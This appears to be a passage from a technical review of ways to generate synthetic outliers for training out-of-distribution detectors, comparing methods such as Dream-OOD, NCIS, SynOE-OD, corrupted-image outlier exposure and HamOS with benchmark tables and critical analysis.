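Early work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator that turns random numbers into images against a discriminator that learns to tell them from real training images. In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues trained a GAN together with a classifier. The GAN generated images near the classifier's decision boundary, and the classifier learned to give those images a low maximum softmax output. Lee and colleagues reported that for CIFAR classifiers the GAN could be a better source of outliers than a real dataset such as SVHN.

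Hendrycks and colleagues compared this method with training on a large collection of real images. They trained a network with Kimin Lee's public code, then fine-tuned the same network with OE on 80 Million Tiny Images. The figures are averages over their OOD test sets, with OOD images as the positive class.

| Training | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
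| No outliers | 32.3% | 88.1% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| GAN outliers | 37.3% | 89.6% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| GAN outliers, then real photographs | 11.8% | 97.2% | 49.0% | 77.9% |

The GAN raised AUROC by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100, but it made FPR95 worse on CIFAR-10. The photographs then added 7.6 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10 and 8.6 on CIFAR-100.

The comparison may slightly understate the GAN's performance. Kimin Lee and colleagues had trained and tuned a separate network for each OOD test set, while Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings and one network for all of them. This is a fairer test of unfamiliar outliers, but other settings might have improved the GAN's results. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't try the GAN on Tiny ImageNet, Places365 or text, because GANs of that kind could not generate such data reliably.

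The GAN method did even worse in later results. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used it as a baseline on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC was 69.21%, against 76.45% for a plain classifier with the MSP. Classification accuracy fell from 79.04% to 70.12%.

### Sampling a generator outside its usual range

Training a GAN and a classifier together is awkward, and using an existing generator makes it unnecessary. In *On Outlier Exposure with Generative Models*, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2022) proposed Generative Outlier Exposure (GOE), which uses a pre-trained generator, without further training, to sample from regions where the ID data are sparse. With BigGAN, which generates images of many classes, they did this by increasing the variance of its random inputs.

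Suppose a generator takes a vector of 128 random numbers, drawn during training from a normal distribution with variance 1. The vector's length is nearly always between 9 and 13.5. Raising the variance to 2 increases the average length to about 16. Almost every sample then lies outside the training range, and the picture is likely to be distorted or to mix features that don't belong together.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier report that GOE works on several image and text datasets, including ImageNet. In their code repository, they write more cautiously that generated outliers "tend to" make a model more robust than uniform noise does, but they give no figure for the difference. They don't mention a comparison with real outliers in either the abstract or the repository.

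Beating uniform noise is a low standard, since uniform noise gave only about half the AUROC gain of 300K Random Images in the distillation experiment by Ma and colleagues. GOE is at least easy to try, because *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.goe*, from the pytorch-ood software library, provides a ready-made set of 50,000 outliers from a BigGAN trained on CIFAR-100.

### Altering generated outliers during training

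A distorted picture may be too easy to reject. Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, made such pictures harder for the network by changing their pixels during training. If E(x) is the energy of an outlier x, they replace x with

x − ε × sign(∇E(x)).

Every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that lowers the energy, so the network scores the altered picture as more like ID data. The network then trains on it with the ordinary OE loss. ACET and DivOE, described earlier, alter their outliers similarly but take several steps. Botschen and colleagues found that a single step worked better than a longer search.

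CIFAR classifiers were fine-tuned for ten epochs with about 10,000 images from a BigGAN. The control used the same images plus random Gaussian noise. The table gives averages over eight OOD test sets with the energy score.

| Training | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 86.9% | 43.7% | 81.8% | 47.5% |
| Generated outliers | 93.8% | 28.9% | 84.4% | 42.4% |
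| Generated outliers with random noise | 96.6% | 16.3% | 91.1% | 31.2% |
| Generated outliers with adversarial changes | 96.8% | 16.0% | 93.7% | 24.7% |

Plain generated outliers help on both datasets, and altering them helps further. Random noise accounts for most of this further gain, with 2.8 of the 3.0 AUROC points on CIFAR-10 and 6.7 of the 9.3 on CIFAR-100. This is surprising because noisy copies of ID images had been useless as outliers. Two of the eight test sets are Gaussian and uniform noise, which may explain part of the gain from noise, since a network trained on noisy outliers has already been trained on similar images.

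Four of the other test sets are cropped or resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, and none is the other CIFAR dataset. Methods that use no outliers also did well on this selection. One is the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the ID classes. On CIFAR-10 it reached an AUROC of 95.6%, higher than training with the unaltered generated outliers achieved.

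The classifier's accuracy fell slightly, from 94.6% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 74.8% on CIFAR-100. Botschen and colleagues also varied how far outside the generator's usual range they sampled, and detection changed little. They leave a test with real outliers to future work, so their results can't show whether 10,000 distorted GAN images work as well as 10,000 photographs.

### Dream-OOD step by step

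Diffusion models produce much more convincing images than early GANs. They start from noise and remove it in many small steps until an image is left. Most of the later work uses Stable Diffusion, which is guided by a written prompt. A text encoder first turns the words of the prompt into vectors called embeddings.

Du and colleagues generate outlier images with Dream-OOD, which works directly with embeddings instead of text prompts for things outside the ID classes. They argue that there are too many such things to list, and that the most useful outliers, those just beyond the edge of an ID class, are nearly impossible to describe in words.

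They begin by training an image encoder on the ID data. It turns each image into a vector z of length one, which training aligns with the text embedding of the correct class name. If T(y) is that embedding, the loss for an image of class y is

−log [exp(T(y)·z/t) / Σ_j exp(T(y_j)·z/t)],

where j runs over the class names and t is a temperature of 0.1. The text encoder stays fixed. After training, the images of each class form a compact cluster in a space that is meant to match the one from which Stable Diffusion takes its instructions.

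Next they look for the edge of each cluster by measuring the distance from each training image's vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among all the training vectors. A large distance means few ID images lie nearby. They draw random new vectors from a normal distribution around these isolated vectors, and keep the candidate with the largest distance to its own k-th neighbour. Values of k between 100 and 500 gave similar results.

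The chosen vector then replaces the embedding of the class name in a prompt of the form "A high-quality photo of a [class name]", and Stable Diffusion generates an image from the result. For a class such as jellyfish, the images become less recognisable as the variance of the random step grows. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, detection was best at a moderate variance of 0.03. At 0.2, the images were so far from the ID data that they no longer helped define the boundary.

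Finally, the classifier trains on the ID data and 100,000 generated outlier images, 1,000 for each class. Its loss adds an energy-based term to the usual cross-entropy. A small extra network converts an image's energy into the probability that the image is ID, and binary cross-entropy penalises errors on both ID images and outliers. This probability is also the detection score.

On CIFAR-100, Dream-OOD reached an average FPR95 of 40.31% and an AUROC of 90.15%, with ID images as positives, compared with 80.15% and 76.45% for the plain MSP baseline. Much simpler uses of the same generator also did well. Prompting it with the names of other classes gave 49.89% and 85.87%, and adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the class names gave 45.33% and 88.83%. Searching for the edge of the ID data lowered FPR95 by 5 to 10 points compared with these simpler methods, a small part of the total gain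 over the baseline. Dream-OOD's score and loss also differ from the baseline's, which may account for some of the rest.

The advantage is smaller with larger images. On ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD had an FPR95 of 38.76% and an AUROC of 92.02%, compared with 41.17% and 91.64% for ReAct, which only limits unusually strong activations in an ordinary classifier and uses no outliers. Dream-OOD was weak on textures, accepting 53.99% of the DTD images as ID, while a nearest-neighbour score with no outliers accepted 12.92%. Generated outliers that resemble the ID objects may be poor examples of images without objects.

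### Generated images against 300K Random Images

In an appendix, Du and colleagues compare their outliers with real ones on CIFAR-100, using the same training configuration for both.

| Outlier set | Number of images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD images | 100,000 | 40.31% | 90.15% |
| 300K Random Images | 300,000 | 54.32% | 91.34% |

The paper concludes that generated images "can match or even outperform" real outliers. This is true on FPR95, where generated images are better than real photographs by 14 points, but they are 1.2 points worse on AUROC.

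Both can be true because FPR95 reflects a single threshold and AUROC reflects all of them. Subtracting the AUROC from 100% gives the share of OOD images accepted, averaged over every possible acceptance rate for ID images. This average is 9.85% when training on generated outliers and 8.66% when training on real ones. The detector trained on photographs therefore accepts fewer OOD images on average, but more at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Someone who can reject at most 5% of ID images would prefer the generated outliers, but the photographs might work better for someone who can tolerate more false alarms.

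The real outliers also performed worse here than they have elsewhere. Du and colleagues' classifier had an FPR95 of 54.32% with 300,000 photographs as outliers, while Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier had an FPR95 of 38.40% with only 1,000. The network, loss and test sets were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Du and colleagues' configuration may not have suited real outliers very well.

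Equal training is rare in this literature, so even this short comparison is valuable. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* also found generated images better, but only better than narrow datasets such as SVHN and CIFAR.

### How much depends on resizing

In *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024) improved on Dream-OOD with their method, NCIS. They argue that because Dream-OOD's image encoder is separate from Stable Diffusion, a vector at the edge of a cluster in the encoder's space may still produce an ordinary in-distribution (ID) image, or one far from the ID data.

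NCIS finds the embeddings using the diffusion model itself. For each training image, it starts from the embedding of the class name and adjusts it in three optimisation steps to help Stable Diffusion remove noise from that image. The adjusted vector represents the image in the space that controls generation.

These vectors may not form round clusters, so NCIS also trains an invertible network that maps them into a simpler space, where some coordinates stay close to zero for every image of a class. Doorenbos and colleagues fit a normal distribution to each class in this space, draw low-probability points from it, map them back and generate images from them. The images include a leopard-print boot for the class leopard and a green clay hamster.

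The table gives FPR95 on CIFAR-100, with ID images as positives.

| OOD test set | MSP, no outliers | Dream-OOD | NCIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 87.35% | 58.75% | 14.43% |
| Places365 | 81.65% | 70.85% | 8.72% |
| LSUN | 76.40% | 24.25% | 21.72% |
| iSUN | 76.00% | 1.10% | 1.42% |
| DTD | 79.35% | 46.60% | 7.9% |
| Average | 80.15% | 40.31% | 10.84% |

Places365, LSUN and iSUN all contain photographs of scenes, but the Dream-OOD detector accepts 70.85% of one set and 1.10% of another. Energy fine-tuning on textures produces a similar split between the two LSUN sets.

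An experiment by Doorenbos and colleagues supports the suspicion that resizing is responsible. Stable Diffusion's images must be shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels for a CIFAR classifier. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies single pixels and leaves hard edges, while bilinear resizing blends neighbouring pixels. The researchers changed the resizing method in stages, training with 6,400 outliers each time.

| Resizing of the outliers | How new embeddings are sampled | Image embeddings | Average FPR95 |
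|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | As in Dream-OOD | Dream-OOD | 48.8% |
| Bilinear | As in Dream-OOD | Dream-OOD | 33.5% |
| Bilinear | Linear version of NCIS | Dream-OOD | 29.5% |
| Bilinear | Linear version of NCIS | NCIS | 20.2% |
| Bilinear | Full NCIS | NCIS | 18.6% |
| Both, chosen at random | Full NCIS | NCIS | 12.8% |

FPR95 falls by 36.0 points from the top row to the bottom. The two changes to resizing account for 21.1 of those points, and NCIS's methods for choosing better outliers account for the other 14.9. When both methods use bilinear resizing, NCIS still has a lower FPR95 than Dream-OOD, 18.6% against 33.5%. Doorenbos and colleagues attribute their headline improvement of 29.47 points on CIFAR-100 to the quality of the outliers, but much of it probably comes from resizing. They copied the baseline figures from Du and colleagues, and the two papers also report different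 training lengths, 250 epochs against 100.

They acknowledge the wider problem, concluding that OOD detectors rely more on low-level statistics than on what an image shows. Choosing the resizing method at random is an easy remedy, because it prevents the classifier from identifying outliers by one kind of edge. NCIS does not include a comparison with a real outlier set, so it is unclear whether the same remedy would improve detectors trained on 300K Random Images.

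The gain is smaller on ImageNet-100, where resizing presumably has less effect. NCIS lowers FPR95 from 38.76% to 33.89% and raises AUROC from 92.02% to 93.32%. Adding more outliers helped throughout, and outliers closer to the ID data worked better until they became too similar to it.

Dream-OOD and NCIS are designed to generate outliers just beyond the ID classes, which should help most with near-OOD data. But the papers test CIFAR-100 classifiers on house numbers, scenes and textures, and ImageNet-100 classifiers on plants, scenes and textures. Neither paper tests a CIFAR-100 classifier on CIFAR-10, where both textures and real photographs have performed poorly as training outliers.

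*GOOD* (2025) steers the diffusion process without further training the generator. At each step, it estimates the finished picture and calculates how a small change would affect the picture's energy or the distance between its features and those of the ID data. It then changes the picture to make it more of an outlier. Varying the step size and starting point produces outliers at different distances from the boundary, which could address Dream-OOD's weakness on textures.

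### Outliers painted into street scenes

The methods described so far generate whole images, but for a self-driving car, an unfamiliar object is usually a small part of an otherwise ordinary scene. An object detector draws boxes around the things it recognises and is trained to treat everything else as background, so it may never draw a box around a sofa on the road.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, generate synthetic outliers with a method called SynOE-OD. They asked ChatGPT to name objects that are unusual in a street scene, and its answers included household items and animals. Stable Diffusion then added these objects to real street photographs, either on an empty stretch of road or in place of a car or other known object. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a written description,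 checked each result and drew a precise box around the new object.

The main training set has 10,702 images with 82,197 ordinary objects and 15,604 painted outliers. Ilyas and colleagues fine-tuned existing object detectors on it with one extra class for everything unfamiliar. The results below are average precision, a percentage that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, raises fewer false alarms and fits the boxes more closely.

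| Test set | Strongest earlier method | Best SynOE-OD detector |
|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 48.5% | 57.6% |
| RoadAnomaly | 22.7% | 29.4% |
| Fishyscapes | 22.7% | 39.2% |

A more direct test of training on outliers compares a detector trained with SynOE-OD to one trained only on the ordinary objects. On RoadObstacle, the detector trained with SynOE-OD found 85.2% of the unfamiliar objects, up from 25.5% without it. Its average precision on ordinary objects was slightly lower, at 40.6% instead of 42.2%. On RoadAnomaly, it found slightly fewer unfamiliar objects, 57.3% against 60.9%, but raised 1,222 false alarms instead of 6,772.

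These results are good evidence that training on generated outliers can help a network detect real ones. If the network had learned only to detect traces that the generator may leave in painted objects, it would have missed the real obstacles in RoadObstacle. The kinds of object in the real images may be less new to the network, because ChatGPT's list includes animals and RoadAnomaly contains flocks of sheep.

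Ilyas and colleagues compare SynOE-OD with earlier detectors, a model trained without outliers, and VOS, which samples outliers as features instead of images. They don't include a detector trained on real outliers. That comparison would be hard to make because it requires many street photographs with unusual objects, and they painted the objects in to avoid collecting such photographs.

### The cost of a generator

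Nobody has to collect or label generated outliers, but Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, which contains 5 billion captioned images from the web, about 63 times as many as in 80 Million Tiny Images. Users of Stable Diffusion, like users of CLIP, therefore still depend on a real collection that nobody could check by hand.

One reply is that the generator already exists and its training cost is spread over millions of users. Someone who needs outliers pays only for the images and can inspect them, which is easier than inspecting the web. Botschen and colleagues have a better answer to concerns about the origin of the data, because they trained their BigGAN only on the ID images. But this generator also produces the least realistic outliers, and they tested it only on CIFAR.

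Generating the images also takes computing time. On ImageNet-100, Du and colleagues needed 8.2 hours to train the image encoder, 10.1 hours to generate 100,000 images and 8.5 hours to train the final classifier. The total of 26.8 hours is more than three times the 8.2 hours needed to train an ordinary classifier. NCIS requires much more computation. Finding the embeddings for CIFAR-100 took about 13 hours on eight A100 processors, though Doorenbos and colleagues found that using a fraction of the training images worked almost as well.

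Generating outliers for CIFAR classifiers is hard to justify when 300K Random Images is free to download. The case for a generator is stronger where no suitable real outliers exist, but general-purpose generators may be least useful there. Doorenbos and colleagues name medical imaging as a field where Stable Diffusion can't produce realistic outliers, and *RODEO* (2025) suggests that models trained on collections such as LAION can generate outliers too far from the ID data. A specialised generator might solve this, but it would need specialised training images.

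### Outliers that turn out to be ID images

Generated outliers can also show classes that the detector should accept. Du and colleagues found that mixing the embeddings of two class names mostly produced ordinary pictures of ID classes rather than something in between. Adding Gaussian noise to an embedding produced either ID images or pictures very far from the class. In SynOE-OD, Stable Diffusion sometimes painted another car where the prompt specified a penguin. Ilyas and colleagues restored the original picture in these cases, which left them with 11% fewer outliers than they had attempted.

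A small share of such mistakes may do little harm. In the earlier example of OE with ten classes and λ = 0.5, if 11% of the outliers look exactly like typical ID images, the loss is lowest when the network assigns the correct class of an ID image a probability of (1 + 0.0055)/1.055 = 0.95. This compares with 1 when no outliers look like ID images and 0.70 when the two overlap completely.

However, the mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. Methods that sample near the edge of a class will mostly reproduce its unusual members, such as a rare breed of dog or a car seen from above. If these appear among the outliers ten times as often as they would under an even spread, the best probability for them falls to 0.68. The detector could then start to reject unusual ID images while its average results hardly change.

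Researchers have tried several remedies for unsuitable generated outliers. Dream-OOD keeps only the candidate furthest from the training data, and NCIS has a setting that controls how far its outliers are from that data. The review of 3D applications mentions two more methods, both from 2023. ATOL adds an auxiliary training task to reduce the harm from faulty outliers, and DOE searches for difficult outliers during training because generated ones may be irrelevant.

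The most direct remedy is to check the generated images with a second model, as Ilyas and colleagues do. This works for street scenes because their second model, Grounding DINO, already recognises cars and penguins. It would probably be much less reliable for tissue samples or machine parts, where a user may again have to check the images by hand.

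## Outliers made from the training data alone

Developers can also make outliers from a detector's own training data by corrupting images, blending the features a network computes for two classes, or sampling new features from the space around the classes. This requires no web collection, licence or pre-trained generator, which helps most in specialised fields where suitable outside images are scarce.

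### Corrupted images

Ma and colleagues' version, Pseudo-Outlier Exposure (POE), applies one of four corruptions to each training image and uses the results as the outlier set for ordinary OE. "Jigsaw" cuts an image into six to eight patches and shuffles them. "Invert" replaces each value v in some of the colour channels with 1 − v. "Mosaic" blurs the image until it is unrecognisable, and "speckle" adds a random fraction of each pixel value to that value. Hendrycks and colleagues had also used shuffled patches, but only to choose λ.

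Ma and colleagues argue that a corruption has to change what the image shows. A mirrored dog is still a dog, and a network can rarely tell that the picture is flipped, so using mirrored dogs as outliers would make the network less confident about ordinary dogs. ID images left in a collected outlier set have the same effect. A mirrored 7, however, is not a digit, so Ma and colleagues allow mirroring as a fifth corruption for digit datasets, except on 0, 1 and 8, which look much the same in a mirror.

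If a corruption preserves the object but leaves a visible trace, the network may learn to detect only the trace, as it probably did with noisy copies of in-distribution images.

The table gives average AUROC for networks trained on the full datasets. The last three rows are ten-class subsets of ImageNet.

| ID dataset | No outliers | 300K Random Images | Corrupted training images |
|---|---|---|---|
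| CIFAR-10 | 79.95% | 93.21% | 92.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.71% | 77.77% | 82.09% |
| SVHN | 96.61% | 99.98% | 99.56% |
| ImageNette | 82.91% | 84.52% | 88.01% |
| ImageFruit | 67.74% | 69.01% | 74.87% |
| ImageMisc | 83.19% | 83.94% | 84.66% |

Corrupted training images come within a point of real photographs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and do better on the other four datasets. Classification accuracy rose slightly on every dataset in the table except ImageMisc, where it fell by 0.4 points. The ImageNet rows may overstate how well the corrupted images work, because the enlarged 300K Random Images were probably blurry. CIFAR-100 gives a fairer test, though the network there had an accuracy of only 57% before it was trained with outliers.

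Ma and colleagues explain the result by saying that corrupted images are near-OOD, so a network that learns to reject them will also reject easier outliers. Their test sets for CIFAR don't include the other CIFAR dataset, which would have been the obvious check. Another possible explanation is that shuffled patches and speckle add hard edges and fine detail to an image, and the detector learned to flag similar artefacts in the resized LSUN scenes. In their dataset distillation experiments on CIFAR-100, corrupted images gave an AUROC of 77.83% on those scenes, against 71.47% for real photographs. On Places365, which also shows scenes, corrupted images did slightly worse than the photographs, at 63.18% against 63.94%.

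The four corruptions didn't help equally. With ten distilled images per class, probably from CIFAR-10, average AUROC was as follows.

| Corruption | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 64.06% |
| Mosaic | 64.74% |
| Invert | 66.48% |
| Jigsaw | 69.33% |
| Speckle | 70.67% |
| All four | 72.50% |

This order is hard to reconcile with the claim that a corruption must destroy the image's meaning. Speckle helped most, though it probably leaves many objects recognisable, while mosaic, which is designed to destroy meaning, helped least. If speckle's random fraction lies between 0 and 1, a pixel value of 0.4 becomes a value between 0.4 and 0.8, so the outline of a dog could easily survive. Destroying the meaning may protect the classifier's accuracy, but something else may make a corrupted image useful as an outlier.

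### Labels between ID and OOD

Some corruptions ruin an image, while others barely affect it. To test the effect of treating them all alike, Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021), in *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, corrupted CIFAR-100 images in 15 ways at five levels of severity. They trained one network to give the corrupted images their original labels and used the OE loss to train another to treat them as outliers.

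Both networks detected OOD images better than an ordinary classifier, although one had learned to treat the corrupted images as OOD and the other as ID. Both also classified images less accurately than the ordinary classifier. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 76.6% when the corrupted images served as outliers. Techapanurak and colleagues conclude that the severely corrupted images had become OOD while the mildly corrupted ones were still ID, so either rule mislabels some of them. They also tried using adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead a classifier, as outliers, but these worked less well than the corrupted images.

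Their remedy is a label that depends on the damage. They first train an ordinary classifier on clean images and measure its accuracy, a, on the training set after each of the 75 corruptions. A new network then learns from the corrupted images with a target of a for the correct class and

(1 − a)/(K − 1)

for each of the other K − 1 classes. Suppose there are ten classes. If the first classifier gets 55% of the images right under heavy blur, a blurred dog has a target of 0.55 for "dog" and 0.05 for each other class. At 10% accuracy the target is 0.10 for every class, exactly as in OE, and at 100% it is an ordinary label.

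To cover the whole range evenly, the procedure draws a random number between 1/K and 1 for each image it corrupts, then picks the corruption whose accuracy is closest to that number. Training the new network from scratch consistently worked better than fine-tuning the first one. Techapanurak and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on the standard benchmarks, using the entropy of the softmax outputs as the outlier score.

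The label only roughly measures how much meaning an image has lost. Every image with a given corruption gets the same label, even though a blur may erase a small bird and leave a bus clear. The label also reflects what confuses a network, and classifiers trained on clean images often fail on noisy pictures that people can still recognise. The method would push these pictures towards OOD.

### Blending the features of two classes

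Seifi and colleagues also tested a version of their detector that uses no outside images and instead makes outliers from the encoder's feature vectors. They expect many real outliers to fall between classes. For example, a network trained without motorcyclists may represent one as something between a pedestrian and a vehicle.

For an ID image with features f_i, they find the most similar features f_j from a different class and compute

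f_o = λf_i + (1 − λ)f_j.

Each blend f_o uses a new λ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. The blend then passes through the projection head, where the same loss term used for textures pushes it away from the ID images.

Suppose features have two dimensions, with a cat at (1, 0), a dog at (0.8, 0.6) and a truck at (0, −1). The cat's cosine similarity is 0.8 to the dog and 0 to the truck, so the method blends the cat with the dog. With λ = 0.5 the result is (0.9, 0.3), which has a similarity of 0.95 to both. A blend of the cat and the truck would be (0.5, −0.5), with a similarity of only 0.71 to each. The network could reject that blend more easily and would learn less from it.

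Some of the blends are hardly outliers. With λ = 0.9, the same cat and dog give (0.98, 0.06), whose similarity to the cat is above 0.99. About 18% of draws of λ fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, including about 10% that fall outside the range from 0 to 1, which puts the blend beyond one of the two images instead of between them. *Manifold Mixup*, the training method that inspired the formula, avoids this problem by blending the labels along with the features. *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data* also assumes that a mixture of several ID samples belongs to none of their classes.

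The blends become harder to distinguish from ID features as training continues, because each class contracts and its neighbours' blends move with it. Seifi and colleagues found that a few epochs were enough and many more could make detection worse. They think the blends help mainly by making the ID classes more compact.

### How much the textures add

The blends are a useful control for the texture experiments. If they improve detection as much as DTD does, textures themselves may matter less than training the detector to separate some other inputs from the classes.

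The table shows average FPR95, with ID images as positives. Seifi and colleagues report the ten-set averages, and the averages without DTD are calculated from their results for each set.

| Network and ID dataset | Test sets | No outliers | Blended features | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All ten | 14.49% | 13.52% | 12.01% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Without DTD | 14.54% | 13.19% | 12.79% |
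| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | All ten | 55.43% | 51.29% | 50.97% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Without DTD | 54.25% | 50.97% | 50.94% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | All ten | 12.90% | 12.49% | 11.35% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Without DTD | 12.71% | 12.04% | 11.40% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | All ten | 71.18% | 53.37% | 45.21% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Without DTD | 70.86% | 52.05% | 43.12% |

For the smaller network on CIFAR-100, textures have no advantage over blends of the training data once the texture test set is excluded. The averages are 50.94% and 50.97%, so the blends alone produce the whole improvement. On CIFAR-10, excluding that test set shrinks the gap from 1.5 points to 0.4.

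However, the CIFAR-10 result for the blends depends heavily on one test set, Places365, where they lowered FPR95 from 26.96% to 14.48%, a far larger fall than on any other set. When Seifi and colleagues scored the same model differently, FPR95 on Places365 was 22.75% with the MSP and 27.24% with the energy, so the low figure may be a fluke of one score. Over the eight sets other than DTD and Places365, FPR95 averages 13.0% with or without the blends, and 11.7% with textures.

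Textures were clearly better than blends for the larger network on CIFAR-100, mostly because of the digit datasets. With textures, the detector accepted 8.58% of MNIST images and 63.7% of SVHN images, compared with 50.05% and 92.15% with blends. On the remaining seven sets, leaving out DTD, it accepted an average of 45.1% with textures and 46.6% with blends. Training on blends of two kinds of object may teach a network little about images that contain no objects, and textures seem to help with some of those images.

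Blends and textures gave almost identical near-OOD results for the smaller network. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell from 41.03% to 36.42% with blends and 36.04% with textures. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset, neither kind of outlier lowered FPR95. AUROC stayed at 73.1% with blends but fell to 71.0% with textures.

In their shorter experiment, Seifi and colleagues also trained one CIFAR-10 model on blends and textures together. Average FPR95 over six test sets was 23.45% without outliers, 22.28% with blends, 19.46% with textures and 18.45% with both.

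Without DTD, the average FPR95 is 24.1% with neither kind of outlier, 23.0% with blends, 21.7% with textures and 20.5% with both. Blends alone lower it by 1.0 point, textures alone by 2.3, and the two together by 3.6. Since the combined gain is about the sum of the separate ones, the network probably learns different things from the two kinds of outlier. Textures helped about twice as much as blends here, but the two helped equally after longer training on CIFAR-100. Without repeated runs, differences of a point or less are weak evidence.

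Adding the blends takes almost no computation, so a fair measure of any collected outlier set is how much it improves detection beyond what the blends achieve. In these experiments, DTD adds only a small improvement on objects and scenes.

### Sampling features around the classes

A blend always lies on a line through two existing features, but other methods sample from a wider region of feature space. The best known is VOS, which assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, fits one to each class and draws outliers from its low-likelihood region.

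The Gaussian assumption can fail badly. Suppose a class contains photographs of cars from the side and from the front, and one feature coordinate is close to −1 for the side views and close to 1 for the front views. A Gaussian fitted to this coordinate peaks at 0, where there are no cars. VOS would treat this empty region as the most typical part of the class and never draw an outlier from it.

Unlike VOS, NPOS doesn't model each class as a Gaussian. It finds ID features in sparse regions and adds random noise to them, much as Dream-OOD does. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that VOS and NPOS produce outliers with too little variety. In their plots, some VOS outliers lie inside ID classes, and NPOS outliers bunch together.

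HamOS moves through feature space step by step and collects outliers along the way. It puts all features on a sphere of radius one and starts at the midpoint between two neighbouring classes. It measures how far a point is from the in-distribution data by averaging the point's distances to the k-th nearest feature in each of the two classes.

In a three-dimensional example, two classes each have one feature on the unit sphere, at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their midpoint on the sphere, (0.71, 0.71, 0), is 0.77 from both. A point further up, at (0.5, 0.5, 0.71), is 1.0 from both, and the pole at (0, 0, 1) is 1.41 from both. HamOS uses the average distance to the classes as an unnormalised probability, so the pole is 1.8 times as probable as the midpoint.

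HamOS moves each point using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method based on mechanics. Each round gives the current point a random push, then computes its path over several small steps as a force draws it towards regions of higher probability. The path can cover a long distance, so successive outliers differ more than they would after small random steps. A final test rejects the new point if it is much more similar to an ID feature than the starting point was. By default, HamOS runs five rounds from each midpoint and keeps the outliers from all of them, which gives the network both difficult and easy examples.

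Li and Zhang fine-tuned pre-trained classifiers for 20 epochs with each method. CIDER, in the first row, is a contrastive method that uses no outliers. HamOS uses CIDER's loss for the ID images. ImageNet-1K is the full 1,000-class dataset. ID images count as positives.

| Method | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | ImageNet-1K, FPR95 | ImageNet-1K, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
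| CIDER | 16.28% | 95.76% | 49.64% | 81.77% | 46.31% | 84.88% |
| VOS | 42.37% | 91.42% | 58.55% | 81.40% | 45.96% | 87.92% |
| NPOS | 14.39% | 96.61% | 51.41% | 81.02% | 50.41% | 83.45% |
| HamOS | 10.48% | 97.11% | 46.68% | 83.64% | 44.59% | 88.59% |

HamOS is the best of the four on all three datasets. Its reported FPR95 improvements of 27.17% on CIFAR-10 and 5.96% on CIFAR-100 are relative reductions. Its FPR95 is 3.9 percentage points lower than that of NPOS on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 points lower than that of CIDER on CIFAR-100. Its classification accuracy is about half a point below that of the original classifiers on both datasets.

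The older methods are less dependable. NPOS easily beats VOS on CIFAR-10 but loses to it on ImageNet-1K. The FPR95 of VOS on CIFAR-10 also had a standard deviation of 21 points between runs. In the OpenOOD results that Seifi and colleagues reproduce for CIFAR-100, VOS accepted 96.05% of OOD images as in-distribution, compared with 82.43% for the plain MSP baseline.

Li and Zhang's main comparison includes no detector trained on real outliers, but results from the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark give a rough idea of how one would compare. Its far-OOD test sets for CIFAR are four of the five that Li and Zhang use, and its MSP baseline has nearly the same AUROC as theirs (90.7% against 91.1% on CIFAR-10, and 77.8% against 77.3% on CIFAR-100). OE with cleaned photographs reached 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and 81.4% on CIFAR-100 in that benchmark, slightly less than the 97.1% and 83.6% of HamOS.

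The outliers explain only part of the HamOS result. HamOS scores a test image by its distance to the nearest ID features, and an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier already reaches 81.0% with that score, without further training. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 averages also exclude the near-OOD sets, which are the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet. In OpenOOD v1.5, real photographs gave OE its clearest lead on those sets.

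## Texture patches as artificial defects in industrial inspection

Texture photographs are widely used in factory inspection as a source of artificial outliers. A manufacturer usually has many photographs of defect-free products but few of defective ones, and can't list every possible defect in advance. The detector therefore learns from defect-free products and has to find scratches, holes and stains it has never seen.

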